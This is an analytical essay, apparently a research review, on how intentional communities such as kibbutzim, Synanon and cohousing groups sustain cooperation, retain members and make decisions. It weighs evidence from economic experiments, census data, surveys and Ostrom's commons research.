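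John Orbell and colleagues had found something similar in 1992. In a largely Mormon town in Utah, Mormon students who went to church more often cooperated more. Churchgoing made no such difference among non-Mormon students in the same town, or among students in a part of Oregon where few people attended church.

The comparison between religious and secular kibbutzim is much shakier. Sosis and Ruffle (2004), in *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, report that members of religious kibbutzim were more cooperative than members of equally collectivised secular ones. But in the raw data from the 18 kibbutzim, the religious members took slightly more, 31.8 shekels on average against 30.3. They took about 10 shekels less only after adjustments for other factors, such as how long people had lived on the kibbutz and how often they ate in the dining hall. The analysis allows these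 factors to have different effects on religious and secular kibbutzim. The main gap reported from such a model usually applies to someone for whom every such factor is zero, which here would be a brand-new member who never eats in the dining hall, so it is weak evidence about typical members.

### Does praying together make people cooperate?

The difference between daily worshippers and other religious men is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that prayer makes men cooperative. A man may go to synagogue every morning and leave money in the envelope because he is already conscientious. Ruffle and Sosis acknowledge this, and the abstract of the journal version, Ruffle's *Does It Pay To Pray?*, proposes only that ritual goes with cooperation "either through selection or a causal relationship". A community would gain either way, since a demanding ritual that only deters uncooperative people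 still leaves it with more cooperative members.

One result hints that ritual does more than select committed members. On the religious kibbutzim, people who had spent more of their lives there took more money. Someone born on the kibbutz took about 8 shekels more than a new arrival, other things equal. This pattern did not show up clearly among the men who prayed daily. Ruffle and Sosis suggest that newcomers arrive enthusiastic, that their enthusiasm fades with the difficulties of living together, and that regular ritual sustains it. But they observed everyone only once, so the daily group may look loyal only because men whose enthusiasm faded stopped attending.

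Still, the experiment avoids some of the worst problems with the historical data. The researchers asked living people about their habits, so the results don't depend on which communes left good archives. Both the daily and the less frequent worshippers lived on religious kibbutzim, so differences of ethnicity or language are less likely to explain the results.

However, how people play a game with one envelope is only distant evidence about whether a community survives. The closest link is economic. Religious kibbutzim have produced more per member than secular ones in every decade of their history, and they came through the crisis of the 1980s without having to privatise. Ruffle and Sosis think cooperation helped. They also mention sound investments, political influence and the sociologist Aryei Fishman's suggestion that religious law kept consumption low. We can't tell from the game how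 much each contributed.

In *Of Course Religious Communities Cooperate. But Maybe…*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban (2013) doubts that cooperation is what draws people to religion. He and Jason Weeden used the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries say whether acts such as lying are ever justified. Religious people were stricter about cheating and lying, but religiosity was about four times as strongly related to views on sex and reproduction as to views on cheating and lying. Once Weeden and Kurzban took views on sex and reproduction into account, the link between religiosity and cooperative morals mostly disappeared. They suspect that people join religious groups largely because the groups support the kind of family life they want, and that cooperation follows from shared interests.

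If so, a commune's rules on sex and marriage might hold it together by attracting people who want the same kind of family, without proving anyone's commitment. The idea deserves more attention in research on communes, where such rules are common. But the survey measures what people say is justifiable, while the kibbutz game measures what they do with money. Kurzban's account also doesn't easily explain why men who pray daily differ from men who don't, since both groups live under the same Orthodox rules on sex and marriage. It could do so only if the daily worshippers also held stricter views on sex and marriage, and the published comparisons don't include those views.

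### What secular groups have going for them

Secular communities survive better in the modern data than in the nineteenth-century data. In Bader and colleagues' sample, 78% of secular communities survived five years, a loss of about 5% a year, compared with 3% for religious communities. The Stephans' figures implied a loss of about 16% a year for secular communities. The directory missed many early failures, which makes the modern groups look more durable than they were, but the gap between religious and secular communities is much smaller than it was. Commitment practices also did not predict how satisfied members were in Rubin and colleagues' more recent survey of living communities.

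The kibbutz games also show that people can cooperate well without religion. Secular kibbutz members took about 5 shekels less from one another than city residents did. They were this generous only with their own community. In a separate set of games, kibbutz members playing against city residents took 35.2 shekels on average, almost exactly what the city residents took.

Sosis and Ruffle found that members of privatised kibbutzim were no more cooperative than city residents. This may be because communal living sustains cooperation, or because kibbutzim whose members already cooperated less were more likely to privatise.

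Eating together was one of two habits that went with more cooperation among the secular members. For each extra weekly meal in the dining hall, a member took about 0.28 shekels less, which would add up to nearly 3 shekels for ten meals a week. Going to concerts, lectures, meetings and other events open to everyone was not associated with cooperation, perhaps because people went to only about two a month. Bader and colleagues also estimate that communities with shared meals survived longer, but their estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

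The other habit was working outside the kibbutz, which was associated with taking about 6 shekels less. These members were typically professionals who earned well above the Israeli average and gave their salaries to the community, though they could have left and kept the money. Ruffle and Sosis interpret their decision to stay as a sign of commitment to equality. It is a good example of a non-religious costly signal, because a free-rider who could earn a surgeon's salary would have little reason to give it up for an equal share. Outside work made no difference to cooperation on the religious kibbutzim, where members had other ways to show their commitment.

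## Why do members stay or leave, and when does staying become entrapment?

A professional who gave her salary to the kibbutz could have kept it by moving to Tel Aviv. In *The Limits of Equality*, Ran Abramitzky (2007) tries to explain why so many people in her position stayed and why others left. He treats the kibbutz as a form of mutual insurance. Most founders were young, had trained together and had similar prospects, and they were moving to a place where malaria could leave half the workforce too sick to work on a given day. None knew who would turn out to be healthy and productive. By agreeing to share equally, each gave up the chance of doing much better than the others to avoid the risk of doing much worse.

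His grandmother benefited from this insurance. Stanford Magazine's *Puzzling Over the Kibbutz Conundrum* (2012) recounts that she joined Kibbutz Negba in the 1930s and was later left with two children when her husband died in the Israeli army. She worked as a seamstress all her life, and the kibbutz gave her round-the-clock nursing care at the end of her life.

An arrangement like this has three problems. Members who turn out to be able can earn more elsewhere, so they have a reason to leave. People who expect to earn little have the most reason to apply, which economists call adverse selection. And any member can free-ride. Ordinary insurers also face the second and third problems, but the first is peculiar to communities that people can leave at will. A fire insurer keeps the premiums of customers whose houses never burn, but a kibbutz member who finds she can earn more outside can leave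 and stop sharing her income.

### When does the higher earner leave?

Suppose two people who don't yet know what they will earn agree to share everything equally. One turns out to earn 100 a year and the other 40, so each gets 70. Beforehand, this was a good bargain for anyone who dislikes risk, because it gave the same average income with no danger of having to live on 40. Afterwards, the higher earner can get 100 by leaving.

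Now add common property, such as houses, a dining hall and a swimming pool. Let it be worth *K* a year to each member who lives there, and nothing to anyone who leaves. The higher earner gets 70 + *K* by staying and 100 by leaving, so she stays if *K* is at least 30. In general, if the two earn *H* and *L*, she stays when

(*H* + *L*)/2 + *K* ≥ *H*, which means *K* ≥ (*H* − *L*)/2

| Value of common property to each member | Higher earner gets by staying | Higher earner gets by leaving | Her choice |
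|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | Leave |
| 20 | 90 | 100 | Leave |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 40 | 110 | 100 | Stay |

The property keeps her there only because she can't take it with her. If she could cash in her share, she would have *K* wherever she lived. The choice would again be between 70 and 100, so she would leave however rich the kibbutz was. Anything that makes leaving expensive in this way is called lock-in. It gave the founders a reason to give up private property even if they cared nothing for socialism. They wanted whoever turned out to be lucky to stay, because when they founded the kibbutz, each of them was as likely as anyone else to need the help.

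If *K* is only 20, the community can still keep her by giving up full equality. It could pay her 80 and the lower earner 60. Counting the property, she would then have 100, which is enough to make her stay, and he would have 80. If she left, he would have only 60, made up of his own 40 and property worth 20. Unequal pay leaves him 20 better off, so he has a selfish reason to vote for it. This depends on the property being something like a swimming pool, which is worth no more to him once she has gone. In Abramitzky's main version, those who remain divide up the leaver's share, so the lower earner ends up with 80 whether she stays or leaves.

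The condition also gives a simple explanation of what went wrong later. If the higher earner's pay rises from 100 to 140, as it might in a technology boom, equal sharing requires a *K* of 50 instead of 30. A debt crisis makes equal sharing harder still by lowering *K*. Israel had a debt crisis in the 1980s and a technology boom in the 1990s.

### Who left and who came

*The effect of redistribution on migration* (Abramitzky 2009) examined who left kibbutzim, using records that linked the same people across the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995. Of the 1,577 kibbutz residents of working age in the sample, 343 (22%) had left by 1995. Those with at least a high school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave than those without. People in high-skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave than others, and people in low-skilled jobs were over 9 points less likely. In the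 city, the leavers earned more than city natives with similar observable characteristics.

Educated and skilled people were more overrepresented among those leaving kibbutzim than among those leaving other rural places. This suggests that equal pay may have played a part, beyond the general tendency of educated people to leave villages. Overall, fewer people left kibbutzim than other rural places, as one would expect if lock-in discouraged leaving.

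Adverse selection was harder to detect because kibbutzim rejected so many applicants. Only 90 of the 16,789 outsiders in the sample moved to a kibbutz. They had been earning about 20% less than those who didn't move, although they were no less educated or skilled. Abramitzky suspects that kibbutzim could check a diploma or an occupation more easily than past earnings, so low earners with decent credentials were admitted. Ninety people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they had all passed the screening, so we can learn little from them about who applied.

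Braude (2019), in a review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, warns against generalising from these twelve years to a movement that began in 1910. This seems right, especially because the period includes the worst of the debt crisis. An able member who left in 1990 may have left because of her kibbutz's debts rather than its equal pay.

### The debt crisis as an experiment

The crisis itself offers better evidence on common wealth. For decades, until the 1980s, kibbutzim guaranteed one another's debts and kept living standards much the same across the movement. When interest rates soared in 1985, the damage to each kibbutz depended heavily on when it had borrowed and how its financial officer had invested. A settlement with the banks and the government then ended the mutual guarantee, so each kibbutz had to live on what it had left. Kibbutzim suddenly had very different values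 of *K*, which Abramitzky attributes largely to luck.

He collected data on 184 kibbutzim. A kibbutz one standard deviation above average on a wealth index had about a 26% chance of keeping full equal sharing, compared with 14% for an average one. Richer kibbutzim also lost fewer members in the period when every kibbutz still shared equally. The average exit rate was about 6%, and it was 0.57 percentage points lower for each step up a four-step credit rating. The number of members made no difference to equality, perhaps because even a kibbutz of 1,000 is small enough for gossip to work.

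The result on equality is more reliable than the one on exit, because most pay reforms came after the credit ratings, whereas many people had already left by 1995, the date of the earliest rating. That rating also took account of debt per member, which rises by a third if a quarter of the members leave and the debt stays the same. Some of the link between poverty and leaving may therefore exist because departures made kibbutzim poorer. Financial officers may also have borrowed more recklessly at kibbutzim that people had other reasons to leave.

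Ideology mattered too. Kibbutzim belonged to federations, and the Artzi federation was more firmly socialist than the larger Takam. Abramitzky later estimated that Artzi kibbutzim were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing. A regression in the 2007 paper that holds wealth and several other factors fixed gives a gap about half as large, 23% for Artzi against 13.5% for Takam. Wealth alone accounts for 14% of the variation in how equal kibbutzim remained, ideology alone for 6%, and the two together for 17%.

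Abramitzky concludes that economic forces dominated. But he measured ideology by federation and by votes for left-wing parties, which are crude guides to how much people cared about equality, while his wealth index combines four financial measures. Because cruder measurement tends to make a factor look weaker, his results may understate the role of ideology. They also leave 83% of the variation unexplained, so they don't strongly support either side of the old argument between economists and sociologists.

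### How many still share equally?

By 2004 only about 15% of kibbutzim kept full equal sharing. The latest University of Haifa survey, *Communal and Hybrid Kibbutzim* (Getz and Goldemberg 2026, in Hebrew), counted 26 communal kibbutzim at the end of 2025, about 10% of all kibbutzim. Adding seven hybrids brings the share to 12.5%. Four of these 33 kibbutzim have decided to give up communal pay.

The number did not fall steadily over those two decades. In an earlier survey from the same institute, Getz (2018) counted 45 communal kibbutzim at the beginning of 2018. By the end of 2020, 39 remained. Some of the 45 had probably been undecided earlier, since about 40 kibbutzim had not yet settled on a system when Abramitzky classified them.

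The gap between the federations has almost disappeared, at 12% of the former Takam kibbutzim and 11% of the former Artzi ones. Stronger socialist conviction seems to have delayed the change more than prevented it.

In a hybrid kibbutz, veteran members can keep sharing equally, but new members get differential pay. The equal-sharing group therefore shrinks as its members age or switch. Getz and Goldemberg expect the hybrid to be a long transition to the newer model. Equal sharing works as insurance, and the hybrid is a considerate way to end it because it keeps the promise to people who paid in for forty years. But it also removes the young earners whose contributions made that promise affordable.

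### What kept equal sharing going for so long?

Kibbutzim had a remedy for each of the three problems. To limit adverse selection, they had applicants live on the kibbutz for a trial period of a year or two before members voted on them. From the mid-1980s, a central organisation also screened applicants and rejected those with especially low skills. Braude notes that such measures made members more alike, which helps people agree to share but weakens the insurance, since a fall in crop prices hits all the members of a farming community at once. A community can also be equal partly because it has excluded poor people. The Forward's *Why The Idea Of An Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always A Myth* objects on moral grounds that kibbutzim excluded unskilled Israeli Jews and those who were not Ashkenazi, meaning of European descent.

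Kibbutzim used social pressure to discourage shirking. Members worked beside their neighbours and ate with them every evening. A veteran of Degania, the first kibbutz, remembered a shirker to whom nobody said a word, but the atmosphere around him at dinner was so uncomfortable that he left the next morning. In four censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members reported longer working hours than other Israeli Jews, so the pressure apparently got people to turn up. It may have done less to make them work hard, because effort is much harder to see than attendance. In a 2005 survey, members of the more equal kibbutzim rated their community's work ethic lower, even among kibbutzim of similar wealth, though they rated its social life higher.

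The third remedy was to adjust the sharing rule. Under the "safety net", the most common arrangement today, members' pay follows the market and part of it goes into a common pool that supports low earners. According to Stanford Magazine, Kibbutz Negba went fifteen years without a new member, then nearly doubled its membership after such a reform.

*The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) uses about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim to study how the change affected members. Because kibbutzim reformed in different years, the study could compare those that had already changed with similar ones that had not. After the reform, members reported higher living standards and a better work ethic, and their support rose for both differential pay and a safety net for weaker members. Even older and less educated members became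 more favourable to market pay, though they stood to fall behind their neighbours. Some knew that their children would leave otherwise. These members are in the position of the lower earner in the example, who is better off earning 60 with a well-paid neighbour than 40 without one.

A kibbutz can also discourage members from leaving by making life inside better, for example by building a pool or providing good nursing care, or by making life outside worse. Kibbutzim did some of both. Members had no savings to leave with, although they usually received a modest sum when they went. For many years kibbutzim did not allow members to go to university. When they relented in the 1970s, they permitted subjects the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which would have been useful anywhere. In the model, raising the higher earner's payoff from staying by 10 has the same effect on their choice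 as lowering their payoff from leaving by 10. The number of people who stay therefore doesn't show whether a community benefited its members or made them worse off.

### Do people stay for one another?

For *Alienation and Charisma* (1980), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki followed 120 American communes in the 1970s and asked members of the urban ones about their relationship with each of the others. Urban communes where more pairs of members said they loved each other had higher turnover and were less stable, even though leaving also meant losing friends.

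One explanation for Zablocki's result is that intense affection is demanding. A commune of twelve people has 66 pairs, and if most of them involve strong feelings, a falling-out or a new romance affects everybody. Instability may also produce strong feelings, since people in a crisis often become close. The result is about whole communes, so it doesn't show that a well-loved person is more likely to leave than a lonely one in the same house. Raymond Bradley, who worked with the same data, argued in *Charisma and Social Structure* (1987) that intensely bonded communes could be stable if they also had a strong power structure. But strong bonds under a powerful leader can also make it very hard to leave.

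### Synanon

Charles Dederich, a recovering alcoholic, founded Synanon in California in 1958 to help people stop using drugs. Its main method was the Game, in which members sat in a circle and attacked one another's faults, often viciously and for hours. Many addicts credited it with saving their lives. In the late 1960s Dederich abandoned the idea that residents would recover and go home, and Synanon became a community for life. People who had never used drugs moved in, and some handed over their property.

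Rod Janzen's history, *The Rise and Fall of Synanon* (2001), traces what followed. The organisation declared itself a religion in the mid-1970s, and members shaved their heads. In 1977 the leadership pressed pregnant women to have abortions and men who had been there for five years or more to have vasectomies, though Dederich exempted himself. Later that year, after his wife died and he found a new partner, he urged couples to separate and take new partners too, and hundreds of people did. Members beat some former residents and outsiders they considered enemies. In 1978 the lawyer Paul Morantz won a $300,000 judgment for a couple after Synanon had held the wife against her will. A few weeks later, two members put a rattlesnake with its rattle cut off in his mailbox, and it bit him when he reached in. In 1980 Dederich pleaded no contest to conspiracy to commit murder, and Synanon closed in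 1991.

The practices that help a community last can work whether or not it deserves to. Synanon lasted 33 years, which made it a success by Kanter's 25-year standard, and it used nearly all the practices on her list. Members gave up drugs, drink, property, outside ties and finally their marriages, and confessed their failings in public. In 1972 Kanter discussed Synanon as a modern community that was good at building commitment, and the evidence available then supported her.

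Several mechanisms combined to keep members from leaving Synanon. A long-standing member had no savings and no outside job, and most of his friends were inside. He had heard for years that addicts who left would relapse and die. The Game, like the milder mutual criticism at Oneida, could build trust, but leaders also learned from it who was having doubts, and the other players could turn on a doubter at the next session. Each sacrifice also made the next harder to refuse. A man who had agreed to a vasectomy for the community's sake would have had to admit a terrible mistake to leave over a haircut or a new wife.

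### Where does commitment become coercion?

Research on groups like this draws heavily on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), which is based on interviews with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through the Chinese Communist programme of "thought reform", most of the Westerners in prison. The book describes eight features of such settings, including control over what people can hear and say, constant confession, and a doctrine that overrides a person's own experience. Later writers applied the list to religious sects, but it is doubtful how far the comparison holds, because most sect members can go home, unlike prisoners in China.

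The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the claim, which many people believed at the time, that the Unification Church brainwashed its members. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she tracked about 1,000 people who attended the church's workshops near London in 1979. Roughly nine in ten did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within a couple of years, which suggests that most people could resist the church's methods.

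Zablocki replied in the late 1990s that such figures were poor evidence about brainwashing. He thought the word could only meaningfully refer to a process that acts on committed members over years, making it psychologically harder to leave until they feel unable to go. Most of Barker's recruits left early, so they provide little evidence about that small core. Critics such as the psychologist Dick Anthony and the sociologist James Richardson thought the concept could not be fixed. Someone who stays because she believes may behave exactly like someone who has lost the ability to doubt, and families had used the theory to justify kidnapping adult converts and "deprogramming" them. In 1990 an American federal court excluded expert testimony based on such theories.

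The critics have the better argument about minds, because nobody can reliably measure a lost capacity to doubt. But we can identify much of what was wrong at Synanon without a theory of the mind. Members may be bound to a group by what they would lose by leaving, such as the swimming pool and the company at dinner. A group coerces them when it adds penalties to stop them going, such as threats, beatings, confiscated documents or the use of their confessions against them. It also matters whether members knew the terms when they joined. The kibbutz founders agreed to give up their property before any of them knew who would want it back, but nobody who entered Synanon in 1965 had agreed to a vasectomy in 1977.

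Some cases are harder to classify. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled several men after they joined another church. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the men asked the Supreme Court of Canada for a share of the assets they had spent their lives building up. The court refused because they had accepted the colony's rules, under which the colony owned everything. One judge, Louis-Philippe Pigeon, dissented because he thought that people who must give up everything they have worked for in order to change their religion are not really free to change it.

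Philosophers disagree in a similar way. Chandran Kukathas has argued since the early 1990s that a group may live by almost any rules so long as its members are free to leave, and that they are still free even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. Susan Moller Okin answered in 2002 that this freedom is of little use to the members with the most reason to leave, because they are also the least able to. She meant girls whom a group has raised to marry early, with little schooling and no knowledge of how to live elsewhere.

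Okin's objection applies to the kibbutz too, in a milder form. The insurance argument justifies lock-in for people who chose it as adults without knowing how they would fare. Their children never made that choice, and under the old rules they reached adulthood with no inheritance and often no diploma. Military service at eighteen did show them how other Israelis lived. Most people who left kibbutzim did so between the ages of 20 and 40. A community that wants its next generation to stay by choice could give young adults a general education, time outside and enough money to start somewhere else. It would lose some of them, probably the more able ones, and on Abramitzky's figures a poor community would find it much harder to withstand those losses than a rich one.

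## Which ways of making decisions serve communities best?

Members who dislike how their community works can leave, or stay and try to change it. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. How much voice members have depends partly on how the community makes decisions, and a small question can be as hard for a procedure to settle as a large one. Cherry Hill, a cohousing community in Massachusetts, argued for 15 years about outdoor cats. About half the members wanted none, and the other half wanted no restrictions. Jerry Koch-Gonzalez and Ted Rau, who live there, describe the dispute in *Politics*, a 2024 issue of the magazine *Communities*.

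### One proposal under five procedures

Imagine that 40 adults live together and divide evenly over a proposal to keep all cats indoors.

If a community has a single leader, anyone can suggest a rule, but only the leader can adopt it, with or without consulting others. This is quick, and having a recognised leader made no clear difference to survival in Bader and colleagues' data. The usual failure is that people stop bringing the leader bad news. Stephen Gaskin led The Farm, a commune that he and his followers founded in Tennessee in 1971. Martin Holsinger, who lived there until 1990, recalls in *Leadership, Democracy, and Autocracy*, a 2026 issue of *Communities*, Gaskin arguing on the commune's television system for taking in more people. The head of the farming crew phoned in to suggest looking after the existing members first. Gaskin lost his temper on air and argued with him again the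 next morning, and the man and his wife soon left.

A council is a small group that decides for everyone. A member sends it a proposal, such as a rule about cats, and the council collects comments, votes or talks until it agrees, and announces the decision. At Twin Oaks, three planners fill this role for staggered terms of 18 months, and the other members can overturn their decisions. Three people can study a question more closely than 40 people in a meeting. But a council hears mostly from those who seek it out, and members who can't replace it have little protection when it governs badly.

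Under majority vote, a meeting debates a proposal, may amend it, and passes it if more than half of those voting support it, though some communities require two-thirds. Voting nearly always settles the matter, but in an evenly divided community the result may depend on who attends. If one cat owner misses the meeting, the rule passes by 20 to 19. The losers still live next door to the winners, so the community needs what political scientists call losers' consent, which means that the losing side accepts the decision as fair. Members who lose repeatedly may stop giving that consent and stop coming to meetings.

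In consensus decision-making, a proposal passes only if no member, or almost none, blocks it. A facilitator presents the proposal, such as a rule about cats, and asks for concerns, and the group revises it to meet them. The facilitator then asks each member to agree, stand aside or block. Members who stand aside don't support the proposal but promise to follow it. Many secular communities learned the method from Caroline Estes, who co-founded Alpha Farm in Oregon in 1972. She adapted it from the Quakers, who hold that everyone has a piece of the truth.

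Consensus typically fails through deadlock. Alexis Zeigler, a founder of Living Energy Farm in Virginia, reports seeing dozens of well-meaning groups torn apart by badly managed consensus. Deadlock favors those who prefer the status quo. If cats already go outdoors and the community can't agree on a rule, the cats keep going outdoors.

Sociocracy, which the Dutch engineer Gerard Endenburg developed from about 1970, gives decisions to circles of four to eight people. Each circle has authority over a defined area, such as the garden or the finances. The cat proposal goes to whichever circle is responsible for pets. That circle asks the rest of the community for their views, drafts a rule, and lets each person in the circle speak in turn. The rule passes by consent, meaning that nobody in the circle objects. If it is unclear which circle should decide, a coordinating circle with two people from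 each main circle settles the question.

Consent is easier to reach than agreement. Koch-Gonzalez and Rau give the example of a member who sees no need to paint a basement. That member might answer no to both "Do you agree?" and "Are you against it?", and under consent the painting goes ahead. An objection must concern the community's needs rather than a personal preference, and members cannot stand aside.

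That distinction can be hard to draw. If a member of the circle objects to cats because she is allergic, her objection could be personal, or it could reflect the community's interest in homes where all its members can breathe. Circles also make rules for people outside them. For example, a cooks' circle can raise the price of everyone's dinner by 50 cents. People with free time may end up running the community because other members can't spare an evening for circle meetings.

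### Why unanimity is harder in a larger group

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the choice between such rules as a trade-off. When more people must agree, a member is less likely to suffer from a decision she opposes, but each decision takes more time and bargaining. A group should therefore require wide agreement on decisions that could seriously harm some members, and much less on minor ones such as the colour of the basement.

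A simple model shows how fast the difficulty grows. Suppose each person with a veto has a chance *p* of using it, independently of the others. A proposal then passes among *n* people with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each member of a group that decides by consensus independently has a 2% chance of blocking a proposal, it passes 89% of the time in a group of six, 74% in a group of 15, 45% in a group of 40 and 13% in a group of 100. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real members influence one another and a good facilitator changes a proposal until fewer people want to block it. But they explain why a household of eight can use consensus happily for years while a village finds it exhausting.

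They also partly explain sociocracy's appeal. A circle of six passes more proposals than a meeting of 40, even if its members are no more agreeable, because only six people have a veto instead of 40.

### Did changing the procedure settle the cat question?

Cherry Hill made decisions by consensus for 18 years before adopting sociocracy around 2012. A circle of six people then took over the question of cats. They discussed it several times with the whole community, drafted a policy, asked for reactions and approved a final version. Few members got the policy they would have chosen, but Koch-Gonzalez and Rau report that people were greatly relieved and that the community had no conflict about cats in the following ten years.

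Both teach sociocracy for a living, and this is a single dispute. After 15 years, members may have been ready to accept almost any decision, including one by majority vote. Still, ten quiet years suggest that the losers accepted the decision. The discussions probably helped, since everyone could speak even though only six people decided.

Marty Klaif, who has lived at Shannon Farm in Virginia for 24 years, replied to their article in the 2026 issue of *Communities*. Klaif complains that teachers of sociocracy compare their method at its best with consensus at its worst, in which everyone decides everything together. Shannon Farm uses consensus, and its 21 committees make most decisions. The committees list significant decisions on the agenda of the monthly meeting, and members have a week to object and send a decision back. Questions that affect the whole community go to the full meeting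 after a committee has worked on them.

If Shannon Farm can't reach consensus at two meetings in a row, it can vote. Klaif thinks the community has voted this way between four and six times in 51 years, though nobody has kept count. The option may matter even when nobody uses it, because a member who blocks a proposal can delay it but can't stop it alone, which gives both sides a reason to compromise.

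Klaif trains people in consensus, so neither account is disinterested. But the two communities are more alike than their advocates' argument suggests. Both let small groups settle most questions, and both have a way to end a deadlock. Cherry Hill's old procedure seems to have had no way to end one, which probably did more to keep the cats on the agenda for 15 years than the difference between consensus and consent did.

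### Who runs a group that has no leaders?

A written procedure doesn't always tell a newcomer who makes the decisions. *The tyranny of structurelessness* (Jo Freeman, 1970) describes the American women's liberation movement, where many groups refused on principle to have leaders or formal rules. Freeman had helped found the first such group in Chicago in 1967. She argued that any group that meets for long will develop a structure, because people differ in talent, confidence and background, and that the group can choose only whether to make that structure formal.

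Without formal rules, a group's structure usually grows out of friendships. Some members see each other between meetings, discuss what is coming up and arrive with similar opinions, though they may not be planning to control the outcome. At the meeting they listen to one another more attentively, interrupt one another less and repeat one another's points. The other members gradually learn whose approval a proposal needs. Because the group never gave these friends any authority, it has no way to hold them to account or take their power away. Freeman added that those who most strongly defended the lack of structure were usually those with the most power under it.

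The same thing can easily happen in an intentional community, where friends may share a kitchen and work for the same cause. It is particularly hard on shy people, new arrivals and parents who have to leave early to put children to bed.

Freeman proposed seven principles, which weren't meant to abolish friendship or copy conventional hierarchies. A group should delegate particular tasks to particular people, keep those people answerable to it, and spread authority among as many members as it reasonably can. It should rotate jobs, though not so fast that nobody learns to do them well, and choose people for ability and interest rather than popularity. It should share information widely and give everyone access to what the work requires. If one member's husband owns the only printing press, for example, she has an unfair say over what the group prints. Formal rules wouldn't remove the informal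 network, but they would give members outside it a way to challenge it.

Sociocracy.info's *Organizational structure and equality* points out that Endenburg was working on the same problem at the same time. He had an organisation and wanted more commitment from the people in it, whereas the women's groups had plenty of commitment but too little organisation to act on it.

Freeman drew on her own experience of the movement, and her essay doesn't count how many groups had formal rules. But a case in *Communities* shows that her argument can apply even to a group with a thorough written procedure. Chris Roth, the magazine's editor, describes an unnamed community that made decisions by consensus. For nearly two decades, its members had elected the board that controlled their land. Around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, a newcomer who had once been a lawyer told them they were breaking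 the law. She and several allies said that ordinary members weren't competent to elect a board and proposed that the board choose its own successors. They threatened to leave if the community refused.

Any member could have blocked the proposal, but several stood aside and nobody did. Major decisions then moved to unannounced gatherings of a few board members and like-minded staff at a smoking shack. Within about two years, the community had overdrawn its savings through two checking accounts that nobody had reconciled, and the board was considering selling the land. The legal warning turned out to be wrong. The five people who had pushed hardest for the change all left anyway, and a later board gave members back their vote.

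Roth opposed the change, and its supporters might tell the story differently. Still, it shows a weakness of consensus other than deadlock. The option of leaving gave five people more influence than the rules did. Everyone has the same veto, but the members who care most about keeping the group together are the least willing to use it against people who say they will leave.

### What 215 communities reported

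Rubin and colleagues provide some evidence on how common informal leadership is. They sent an 80-question survey to more than 1,400 communities in the movement's main directory and got usable replies from 215. Of the 193 that said how they made major decisions, 72% used consensus, 14% voted, 9% had a council and 5% followed a single leader.

On a separate question about leadership, respondents could choose one leader who makes all the decisions, a small group of leaders, informal leaders only, or no leader, with members "functionally equal in decision-making". Rubin and colleagues counted only the last answer, which 34% chose, as an egalitarian structure. If roughly the same communities answered both questions, at least half of those using consensus had leaders of some kind.

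The respondents also rated their community's decision-making on 13 statements, which Rubin and colleagues combined into a ten-point satisfaction scale. The average was 6.7. After adjustment for other factors, communities with an egalitarian structure scored 0.88 points higher than the others, or about half a standard deviation. The use of consensus, the community's age and its number of commitment mechanisms had no significant effect. Communities that were at least 75% white were less satisfied, which the researchers contrast with the older finding that ethnically uniform communities last longer. All the factors together explained only 11% of the variation in satisfaction.

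Rubin and colleagues conclude that a structure designed for equality matters more than whether a community practises equality, but the wording of their questions suggests almost the reverse. They measured practice by asking what method the community used, which might be only its official rule, and structure by asking whether it in fact had leaders, including informal ones. On this reading, members are happier with decisions when power is equal in practice, which a rule requiring consensus doesn't guarantee. This fits Freeman's argument that groups without formal leaders can still have informal ones.

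The result may also be partly circular, which is the study's main weakness. Rubin and colleagues present satisfaction as a measure of a community's success in pursuing its purpose, but all 13 statements are about decision-making, such as "is fair to all involved", "involves everyone" and "excludes some voices". Someone who has just described the members as functionally equal is unlikely to say that the process excludes people, so some of the 0.88 points may come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

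Usually, only one person answered for each community, too. People who volunteer to complete an 80-question survey on behalf of their neighbours are likely to be among the most involved, and may be part of the network of friends that Freeman described. Such people tend to think that decisions go well. Surveying several randomly chosen members in each community would show whether quieter members agree.

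The survey's failure to detect some effects is also weaker evidence against them than it looks. Consensus was associated with 0.35 points more satisfaction, but the sample of about 150 communities was too small to distinguish that from zero. Only a handful of communities banned alcohol or took members' property, so the survey provides little evidence about what such strict rules do. It also doesn't contradict Sosis and Bressler, who studied how long communes survived, not how members felt about meetings.

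### Ostrom's eight principles

Better evidence on self-government comes from people who share a fishery or an irrigation canal. Each user gains by taking a little more, but if everyone does so, the resource runs out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that many groups of users had prevented this themselves, some for centuries, although many economists had thought that only private ownership or government control could do so. She proposed eight design principles that the lasting arrangements had in common.

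Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 later studies relevant to the design principles. They took 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded whether each principle was present and whether the users had managed the resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all.

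| Ostrom's principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Users' benefits are in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
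| 4a. Monitors check on the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users have quick, cheap, local ways to resolve conflicts | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Outside authorities let users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
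| 8. Small organisations work within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

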